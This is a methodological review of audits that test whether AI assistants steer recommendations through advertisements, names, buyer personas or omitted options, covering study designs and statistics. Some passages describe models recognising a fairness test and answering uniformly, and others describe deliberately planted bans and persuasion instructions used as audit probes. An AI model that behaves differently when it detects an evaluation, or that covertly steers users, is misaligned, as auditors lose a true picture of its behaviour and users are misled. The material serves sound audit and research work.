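In a further experiment, three models explained their choices in free text. They acknowledged the advertisement in 29.9% of answers overall (56.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 28.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.2% for GPT-4.1). Answers repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims when the model chose the advertised drug and 19.4% when it chose another. That gap is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because anyone recommending a drug will mention its merits. A better comparison would be with answers in which the model chose the same drug without seeing the advertisement.

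An advertisement also adds two things to the prompt, a sales message and another mention of the drug's name. An auditor can separate their effects with a third version that names the drug in a neutral sentence. If that version raises the drug's share just as much, the mention alone explains the effect.

The researchers inserted the advertisements themselves, so the study measures how models respond to advertising, not how often real users see it. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of the evidence on commercial influence, found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering.

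### Randomised doctor profiles

Gillani and Baig also tested choice from a supplied list, but varied many details at once. Each prompt described a patient and showed five invented family doctors, and the model had to recommend one. They independently randomised each doctor's rating, fee, number of reviews and other attributes, along with a name that signalled gender and ethnicity. Highly rated doctors therefore had the same mix of fees, names and list positions, on average, as poorly rated ones, so the difference in how often the models chose the two groups is the effect of the rating. This design, called a conjoint experiment, replaces many paired tests.

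The seven models were GPT-4o mini and six small open-weight models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave 40,068 usable responses. A model that ignored the profiles would choose each doctor 20% of the time.

| Change in the profile | Effect on the chance of being chosen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points | 30.5 to 32.3 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 | −21.0 to −19.1 |
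| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | 7.6 to 9.3 |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −6.2 | −7.3 to −5.0 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 | 1.7 to 4.0 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 | 1.7 to 3.9 |
| Woman's name instead of man's | +2.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 | −0.8 to 1.3 |

The name effects are small and run in the opposite direction to the discrimination found in the résumé experiments. The intervals also understate the uncertainty. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only four first names and four surnames, and Gillani and Baig had planned to check that the particular name made no difference within a combination. The check failed because some names did clearly better than others that signalled the same group, so the Hispanic effect could come partly from a few popular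 names. The intervals do not account for this because they treat each set of five doctors as the independent unit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit that used 36 founders' names, calculated its uncertainty by name instead, which is safer.

Gillani and Baig convert the effects into dollars. The $100 fee increase caused a drop of 20.0 points, or 0.2 points per dollar, so the 2.5-point gain from a woman's name was worth about $12.50 per visit. But the first $50 of the increase caused a drop of 14.5 points and the second only 5.6. A woman's name would be worth about $9 at the first rate and $23 at the second, so the conversion is only approximate.

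The models also generated a reason for each choice. At most 0.03% of these reasons mentioned the doctor's gender or ethnicity, and at most 4% mentioned list position. An auditor who relied on these reasons would have missed the name effects.

In a small pilot, four Claude models chose from the same first 50 sets of doctors. They picked doctors with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time and doctors with White names 12% to 19% of the time. The models may share this pattern because they saw the same sets. If the doctors with East Asian names happened to have better ratings or lower fees in those sets, all four models would have favoured them. Gillani and Baig treat the pilot as descriptive only.

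### The same request from ten buyers

*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested generated lists by putting a description of the buyer, such as a solo founder in the United States or a finance manager in Germany, before requests such as "best CRM software". The study covered ten buyers and eight requests, with ten runs of each combination, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only four of the requests. There were 2,000 runs across all models. The researchers work for Unusual, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and the paper advises companies to write separate content for each type of buyer.

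The researchers measured the overlap between lists for different buyers and compared it with a noise floor, the variation between lists for the same buyer. The table gives average Jaccard similarities.

| Model and reasoning effort | Same buyer | Different buyers | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.19) |
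| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.26) |

However, the two similarity columns are not quite comparable. For the same buyer, Jack and colleagues split the ten runs in half and compared all the brands from one half with all those from the other. For different buyers, they compared all the brands from each buyer's ten runs. More runs collect more one-off names, which can lower the similarity even if the buyer makes no difference. Suppose every answer, whoever the buyer is, contains the same four brands plus one that never recurs. Two sets of five runs would share 4 of 14 brands, a similarity of 0.29, while two sets of ten would share 4 of 24, a similarity of 0.17, which is 0.12 lower.

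The mismatch can also hide part of a real effect. If the extra names come from a limited group of brands that each appear now and then, two sets of ten runs will overlap more than two sets of five. Comparing five runs with five would avoid both problems. The buyer probably still has some effect, since the study found that naming a region brought in regional products such as lexoffice, a German accounting program.

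The sets of category leaders differed by 20% to 29% between buyers, while the sets of mid-market brands differed by 39% to 75%. The samples were too small to calculate a noise floor for each tier, so the mid-market sets may have differed more only because those brands vary more from run to run.

### Deciding whether a difference is warranted

A real difference is not necessarily a fault. Jack and colleagues note that an assistant may be ignoring relevant information if it recommends the same software to a solo founder and a corporate vice-president. They could not tell whether the differences they found were helpful, because they had no independent standard for which brands suited which buyer.

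The auditor should decide before the runs what the detail ought to change:

| Detail | What should happen to the options |
|---|---|
| Country | Products that are unavailable there should disappear, and local ones may appear |
| Budget | Suitable options that the user can afford should appear |
| Doctor or patient asking | The options may differ where only a doctor can prescribe or administer them |
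| Gender | Contraceptives may differ, but laptops should not |
| Name | Usually nothing |
| Advertisement | Nothing, unless it supplies a true and relevant fact that the model lacked |

When the prompts differ in the user's budget or country, identical lists can be a fault. If the assistant gives the same list to a user with $50 to spend and one with $5,000, it has probably ignored the budget.

The direction of a change is easier to judge than its size. In the doctor audit, a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 was worth $366 per visit for a patient new in town, but $47 for an uninsured patient paying out of pocket. Fees should matter more to the uninsured patient, so a drop makes sense. Whether that patient should accept the lower rating to save $47 depends on the patient's priorities, which the prompt did not state.

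Details such as age, job and neighbourhood are harder to judge because they are often related to what a user needs but don't establish it. An assistant might offer cheaper hotels to a student because students tend to have less money. The auditor can test for this guess by adding the same budget to both prompts. If the difference disappears, the assistant was probably using the detail to guess the budget. If it remains, that guess cannot explain it. Whether the guess was acceptable depends on how reliable it is and how much a wrong guess would harm the user. A wealthy student who is shown cheap hotels can ask for better ones, but a patient who never hears of a treatment has no reason to ask about it.

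An auditor can also check suitability directly by asking people who know the market to rate how well each generated list suits each user, without telling them which user got which list. If the founder's lists suit the founder better and the vice-president's lists suit the vice-president better, the assistant has adapted usefully. If one user's lists suit both users better, the assistant has given the other user worse advice.

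The prompt must not ask for the difference the auditor hopes to measure. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) had GPT-4o list ten types of product for each of 15 race and gender groups, and collected 225 answers. Words such as "headphones" and "smartwatch" were typical of the lists for White people, while "hair" and "oil" were typical of the lists for Black people. But the prompt named the group and asked why its members would need or benefit from each product, so a model that follows the prompt will look for differences between groups. A fairer test would mention the group in passing and ask an ordinary question.

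### Why apparent name effects need caution

Audits of how models treat names have produced conflicting results. A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications they gave the models to judge differed only in the applicant's name.

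The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the 0.090-point difference in the earlier study. The 95% interval was 0.002 to 0.092, so a small advantage is possible.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, say the replication found that the answer format, rating or ranking, had effects rivalling those of demographics. Vohra and Ravikiran themselves report list position, not answer format, as the comparable effect. Candidates listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same ranking was 0.049, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, in the doctor audit, moving from first to fifth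 in the list mattered more than any difference in names. An auditor who always put one group first could easily mistake a position effect for bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly published a false effect of wording. In one check, rewording the instructions seemed to move the result for Black names by 0.32 points. But the groups being compared had received different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

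When the models ranked four copies of one application, they gave all four the same rank every time, whether the copies differed in a name that signalled race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties are therefore no evidence of how a model would treat candidates who differ in quality. To get a usable result, the researchers had to hide the comparison by mixing in applications of varying quality. An option-set audit normally sends the two versions in separate conversations, which at least keeps them out of the same context.

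Young and Matthews tested whether models assess pain differently by race and sex. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same cases under eight patient identities, signalled either by a label such as "Black woman" or by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Differences between models were much larger. Depending on the model, the same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

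Part of that null result was inevitable. Young and Matthews used six cases of their own and 50 from an existing set, and treated each case as one observation. With six cases, the p-value cannot fall below 2 ÷ 2⁶, or 0.031, even if all six differences point the same way. To be significant after their correction for seven comparisons, the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.007. They acknowledge this limit and rely mainly on the other 50 cases.

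Unlike the two null studies, the doctor audit found name effects. Its models were mostly smaller than theirs, and each had to choose exactly one doctor, so a slight preference could decide the outcome. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and Young and Matthews had the models assess one patient at a time. None of the three studies tested whether a name changes a generated list of options.

### Planning the comparison

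For generated lists, the auditor can run the test as follows:

1. Write at least 20 wordings of the request. Make two versions of each that differ only in the detail.
2. If the detail is a name, use many names per group and spread them evenly over the wordings.
3. Choose one or two outcomes in advance, such as the share of answers that name at least one free service.
4. Add a pair that should differ, such as a low and a high budget, and a pair that should not, such as two hobbies.
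5. Send each version several times in fresh conversations, alternating between them.
6. Calculate the difference separately for each wording, then average the differences.

The pair that should differ shows whether the audit can detect an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated an added gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48, but could not distinguish their estimate for a gap of 0.10 from zero.

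An auditor needs to test several wordings because a detail's effect may depend on the rest of the prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used 12 models to repeat earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations. Adding about thirty tokens to the user's message removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. An auditor who tested only one wording might have reported either a strong effect or none.

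To test the average difference, the auditor can adapt the shuffling test for twin accounts by randomly flipping the sign of each wording's difference instead of reassigning accounts. With five wordings, a p-value that counts differences in either direction is always at least 0.06. An auditor who corrects for seven comparisons needs at least nine wordings for any result to be statistically significant.

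### Correcting for many tests

At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests of details that make no difference will produce about two false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Open lists make this worse because every option can become a separate test. Five details and 40 options give 200 tests and about ten false positives.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, made 18 comparisons between groups, so it required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.0028.

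Two other methods discard fewer real effects. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *k*th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k* ÷ the number of tests. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Here are all three for five invented results:

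| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) |
| 0.011 | 0.010 (fail) | 0.0125 (pass) | 0.020 (pass) |
| 0.020 | 0.010 (fail) | 0.0167 (fail) | 0.030 (pass) |
| 0.034 | 0.010 (fail) | not tested | 0.040 (pass) |
| 0.300 | 0.010 (fail) | not tested | 0.050 (fail) |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive among all the tests to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It suits a broad search for effects that the auditor will test again with new runs, while Holm is better for a public accusation of bias. The auditor has to choose the method and the list of tests before seeing the results.

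### When a test finds no difference

A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few runs to detect one. To show that a difference is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses, before seeing the results, a margin below which a difference would not matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus that margin, the auditor can call the two versions equivalent.

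Gillani and Baig set a margin of 1.5 percentage points. Their results include four different outcomes. The intervals below are 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter.

| Comparison | Difference in points | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name with man's | +2.5 (1.8 to 3.2) | A difference larger than the margin |
| Black name with White | +1.3 (0.3 to 2.4) | A difference that may be smaller than the margin |
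| East Asian name with White | +0.3 (−0.8 to 1.3) | Equivalence |
| Black man's name with White man's | +0.5 (−1.0 to 2.1) | Neither a difference nor equivalence |

These readings take the intervals at face value, although the failed name check suggests that they are too narrow.

An auditor also has to establish equivalence separately for each setting and outcome. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier study's, but they could not do so in lending or triage. Young and Matthews found that every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. For opioids, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in their first study. A hospital could cite the pain result as evidence of similar pain ratings, but not of equal treatment.

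An auditor can estimate from a trial how small a difference the full test will be able to detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of wordings)

If the differences in appearance rate between the two versions have a standard deviation of 30 points across wordings, testing 50 wordings gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points at the 5% threshold, before any correction for multiple tests. Having the same chance of detecting a 6-point difference would take about 200 wordings.

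## What these audits can and cannot detect

Suppose an auditor asks an AI assistant about counselling in many wordings, and the assistant never mentions public clinic G, which is on the health register. The omission has at least six possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The auditor can test each one, starting with the easiest to check.

| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
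|---|---|---|
| The matcher missed G | Search the raw answers for every name G uses | G turns up |
| The menu is wrong | Confirm that G is open, takes new patients and fits the request | G fails one of these checks |
| The list was too short | Ask for 20 or 40 options | G appears further down |
| Search did not return G | Read the search record, then rerun the request with G's web page in the prompt | G is absent from the record but appears in the new answers |
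| The model has no information about G | Turn search off and ask for checkable facts about G | The model gives none, or gets them wrong |
| The model judged G unsuitable | Offer G in a list of similar clinics, then check it against each requirement the user stated | The model passes over G; if G meets every requirement, the advice may be at fault |

When a model omits an option, missing information is a less likely explanation if the option is famous than if it is a local clinic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the strongest models had stored over 95% of the facts in its benchmark, and that failure to recall stored facts was the main source of error. Reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts, so the auditor can also rerun the request at a higher reasoning effort. The questions about G should ask for facts that are hard to guess, because a model can produce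 plausible opening hours for a clinic that does not exist.

A search record can narrow down why a brand is missing from an answer, but it can't establish the reason. Jack and colleagues warn that a brand may appear in the search results but not in the answer because it was irrelevant, the list was full, or the text snippet did not show its name. A brand may also be absent from the record because the model had already selected other brands when it wrote its search queries.

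A broad reference menu can make ordinary selectiveness look like mass omission. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* describes an audit by Pitenin (2026) in which 85.6% of a market's 4,776 venues never appeared in 2,208 answers from four assistants. Many of those venues may have suited none of the requests. The housing study used a narrower menu for each user, limited to the flats that person could take. Pitenin also found that assistants recommended 93 permanently closed venues, which is much harder to attribute to selectiveness.

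### Naming an option and selecting it

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, a November 2026 study led by NVIDIA Research, includes several of these tests. The researchers took requests posted on Reddit in early 2019 and compared models' recommendations with the products named in the replies. On 800 car requests, GPT-5.4 (GPT-5 in the paper's tables) matched the top community suggestion in 6.8% of answers and any community suggestion in 24.8%. The other six models scored slightly lower on both.

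These figures do not mean that three-quarters of the recommendations were bad. The typical car request had five replies, and in a larger set of car requests the top suggestion came from a single comment 82% of the time. An AI-assisted check of 197 suggestions stored for headphone requests found that commenters had endorsed only 94 of them, some conditionally or only as a product family. Another 71 were fragments or were not products. The models could also recommend cars launched after 2019, which no reply could have named.

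The researchers then tested whether models preferred the community's suggestion to their own. For each of 150 car requests, they fixed one community suggestion in advance and collected three recommendations from each of six models. When a recommendation differed from the community's suggestion, they had the same model compare the two cars in a fresh conversation, without telling it the source of either. They presented each pair in both orders and let the model declare a tie or decline to choose. The models preferred the community's suggestion in both orders in only 1.9% to 6.5% of these disagreements.

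This result mainly measures consistency. It does not show that the models were right, because each one judged its own choice. If a model's training data led it to treat an unreliable car as reliable, the same error could lead it to recommend that car and then prefer it in the comparison. Inconsistent judgments can also produce a low rate. Llama-8B had the lowest, at 1.9%, but in about a quarter of its trials it picked whichever car came first, so neither car could win in both orders in those trials.

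Checking recommendations against the user's requirements avoids this circularity. The researchers found 149 car requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission, and compared 3,129 answers with official fuel-economy records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed 34 violations and 356 suitable configurations, but most of the other 2,739 answers were too vague or too poorly documented to judge. GPT-5.4 had no confirmed violations, but the researchers could confirm only 80 of its 447 answers as suitable.

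To separate naming from selecting, the researchers asked for three lists of 20 plausible products, merged them into a pool of up to 40, and had the model choose one product.

| Model and product | Pool includes a community suggestion | Model selects one when it is there | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, cars | 80.7% | 30.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, laptops | 90.3% | 24.9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, headphones | 65.3% | 24.0% | 16% |
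| Llama-70B, cars | 76.6% | 26.5% | 20% |
| Llama-70B, laptops | 95.5% | 47.0% | 45% |
| Llama-70B, headphones | 57.1% | 39.3% | 22% |

For cars, GPT-5.4 named no community suggestion in 19% of requests, and in about 56% it named one but chose something else. An auditor who saw only the final pick would have counted both as omissions. List length also affected the results. Llama-70B's first 10 names included a community suggestion for 59.6% of car requests, 17 points less than for all 40 names.

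When an auditor supplies the missing option, a model could select it just because it is less popular than the others. When the researchers put one community suggestion among four popular products, four models selected it 46% to 63% of the time for cars, laptops and headphones. Always choosing the least popular product, regardless of the request, would have done better than every model, with 86% for cars. An auditor who supplies clinic G should therefore put it beside equally obscure clinics. With pairs of cars of similar popularity, GPT-5.4 selected the community's car in 57% of the cases where it chose either one, with an interval of 46% to 67%, which is compatible with choosing at random.

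### Ten bias audits and the trouble with league tables

An audit can reliably detect a fault and still be useless for ranking assistants. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten tests of occupational gender bias and ran them on the same ten models. Eight tests detected bias clearly above zero. The other two, both widely cited, found almost none because most models now answer their questions with "unknown" or "equal".

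The eight tests did not agree on which model was worst. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12. With only nine models, W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the study rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to check whether the tests disagreed only because the original models were too similar to rank. The two halves of several tests then ranked the models more similarly, but different tests still disagreed with each other, which suggests that they measure different things. The direction of bias also depended on the format. Models favoured women when they had to pick one of two equal job candidates, but followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely about people in various occupations.

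Refusals also complicate rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every hiring choice, which may well be the right response, and so dropped out of the ranking. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome.

Even one test may need far more prompts to rank similar models than to detect a fault. If *r* is the test's reliability (the corrected correlation between its two halves) and *t* is the target,

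prompts needed = current prompts × *t*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *t*)]

One test had 40 prompts and a reliability of 0.39, so it would need about 250 prompts to reach 0.80. Another had 32 prompts and a reliability of 0.11, so it would need about 1,000.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) found that 9 of 28 model pairs reversed order when the task format changed. With the same number of answers, a single prompt template reversed 20.6% of rankings relative to the full reference set, while a random sample of templates reversed 4.8%.

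Neither study measured option sets, but ranking assistants by coverage has the same weaknesses and also depends on the choice of menu. A claim that one assistant is worse than another is credible if the order stays the same with a second menu, new wordings and a different list length. Otherwise the auditor should publish the scores without ranking the assistants.

### Measuring power with a planted omission

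An audit that finds no omission may have been unable to detect one. The auditor can measure its power by planting an omission through the API, using a system prompt that tells the model never to name a certain option:

1. **Choose options that the assistant normally names often.** Banning one that never appears would change nothing.
2. **Have a colleague prepare the test assistants.** Some get a system prompt that bans one option, and the others get a harmless instruction of similar length. The colleague keeps the key.
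3. **Fix the rule for reporting an omission**, then run the whole audit on every assistant, including extraction and matching.
4. **Report two rates**: the share of planted omissions the audit found, and the share of clean assistants for which it falsely reported one.

The colleague should also plant weaker omissions. Suppose an option normally appears in 60% of answers, and the auditor reports an omission if it is absent from all 20 runs. A ban that the model always follows will trigger this rule every time. If the ban applies to a random half of the conversations, the option will still appear in 30% of answers, and the rule will trigger less than 0.1% of the time (0.7²⁰). Comparing the 20 runs with 20 from a copy of the model without the ban would detect the drop about half the time, and comparing 60 runs of each would detect it about nine times in ten. But the auditor rarely has such a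 copy outside an experiment.

Liu and Yang (2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*) used a similar design to test an AI auditor. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes for stroke patients, and mixed in 8 clean models. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only queries, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this counts as 23 successes in 24, with an interval of 80% to 99%. But of the 1,089 problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check fixed in advance, mostly because they were real irregularities too small to count. The false-alarm rate matters too, because an auditor that reports everything will have high power.

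Missing items can be much harder to find than wrong ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers either deleted two valid entries from an answer list or added two wrong ones. A small model reviewing the lists caught 71% of the wrong entries and 10% of the deletions. A larger model narrowed the gap only by proposing many unsupported additions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) similarly concluded that finding omissions in clinical notes requires an external reference. An auditor therefore cannot replace the reference menu by asking a second model what is missing.

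An audit's power to detect steering also depends on what the auditor plants and how the auditor words the requests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an auditing model that recovered planted racial biases more often than gender biases, and age biases least often. In *Just Ask for a Table*, requesting a comparison worked better against sponsorship than any other addition to the prompt, cutting GPT-4o's rate from 45% to zero. An auditor who requested tables because they are easy to parse would have missed that steering.

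A planted ban is probably easier to detect than an omission that arises from training, which may appear with some wordings and not others. Power measured on planted bans therefore probably overstates the power to detect natural omissions. If the audit often misses even planted bans, the auditor should report a null result as underpowered, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) advises for tests of models' internal representations.

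### Intent and harm

If a system prompt bans clinic A and the assistant omits clinic G by accident, both have an appearance rate of zero, and an auditor cannot tell from the answers alone which omission was deliberate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that tests of outputs can reveal a behaviour without showing what inside the model produced it.

Access to a model's internals can reveal bias that output tests miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed how models internally represented concepts such as gender during simulated high-stakes decisions. They found that the decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where output tests had suggested little or no bias. But such evidence doesn't show a company's motives. In the airline case, investigators learned about intent from staff talk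 of "screen science" and Robert Crandall's testimony. For an assistant, the equivalent would be system prompts, contracts or internal messages.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used small classifiers to test when access matters. More queries and computing power did more than access to improve estimates of the gap between two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a response to a different input. By analogy, an auditor who wants better estimates of appearance rates should ask for more runs, while one who suspects that the company treats auditors differently from the public needs access.

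Harm depends on what users do after reading the answer. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked people's conversations with assistants to their browsing. When an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent sign of interest in it, the chance that they searched Google for the brand in the next week was 7.2%, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. Visits to the brand's own site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%. Comparable brands that the same answers did not name gained much less, so the recommendations probably caused some of the increase. But the users were not randomly assigned, and Iannelli and Ai, who work for the marketing-data company Scrunch AI, do not disclose how many users they studied. They also did not observe purchases. The study suggests that omitted sellers lose attention, but it does not show that buyers end up worse off.

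A randomised experiment comes closer to measuring harm. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. An audit that recorded only names and positions could have missed most of this effect.

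The participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Persuasion had changed what people chose without measurably reducing how much they valued it, although the share who kept the book was about 5 percentage points lower after they learned of the steering. To show that an omission harms users, researchers would similarly have to give some users a list with the missing option and others a list without it, then compare the outcomes.

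### New versions and published menus

Audit findings apply to the model version tested and may not hold for another. On the same 50 questions, Jack and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 named 10.6 distinct brands per run and GPT-5.5 named 16.4, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differed little (12.4 and 13.0). An omission caused by a short list could therefore disappear after one update but remain after another. The auditor can rerun a small fixed set of prompts after each release to decide whether to repeat the full audit.

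Critics can check a published menu, but companies can also optimise for it. Jack and colleagues advise little-known brands to get onto authority lists and into comparison articles. A brand that does this may appear in both the assistant's answers and any menu built from those lists, without becoming a better choice. A developer could also train its assistant to name the published options.

Auditors can check whether an assistant has improved beyond the published options by splitting the menu at random before the audit, publishing one half, and having an independent party keep the other half private. If coverage later rises from 50% to 80% on the published half but stays at 50% on the private half, the assistant has probably improved only on the published options.

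### Claims and evidence

| Claim | Evidence needed | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant omits this option | A valid menu entry, many wordings, and a search of the raw answers | Trusting the matcher |
| The model has no information about it | Wrong or missing answers to direct questions, with search off | Inferring ignorance from absence |
| The advice is bad | A violated requirement, a better option by the user's criteria, or independent judges | Treating disagreement with a reference list as error |
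| The assistant omits nothing important | A complete menu and high measured power | Reading a null result as proof |
| One assistant is worse than another | The same order under other menus, wordings and scores | Ranking on a single test |
| The company hides the option on purpose | Instructions, contracts, messages or testimony | Inferring motive from a pattern in the answers |
| Users are harmed | Comparable users' choices and outcomes with and without the option | Counting the omission itself as harm |
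| The finding still holds | A rerun on the current version, including unpublished menu entries | Citing an old result for a new model |
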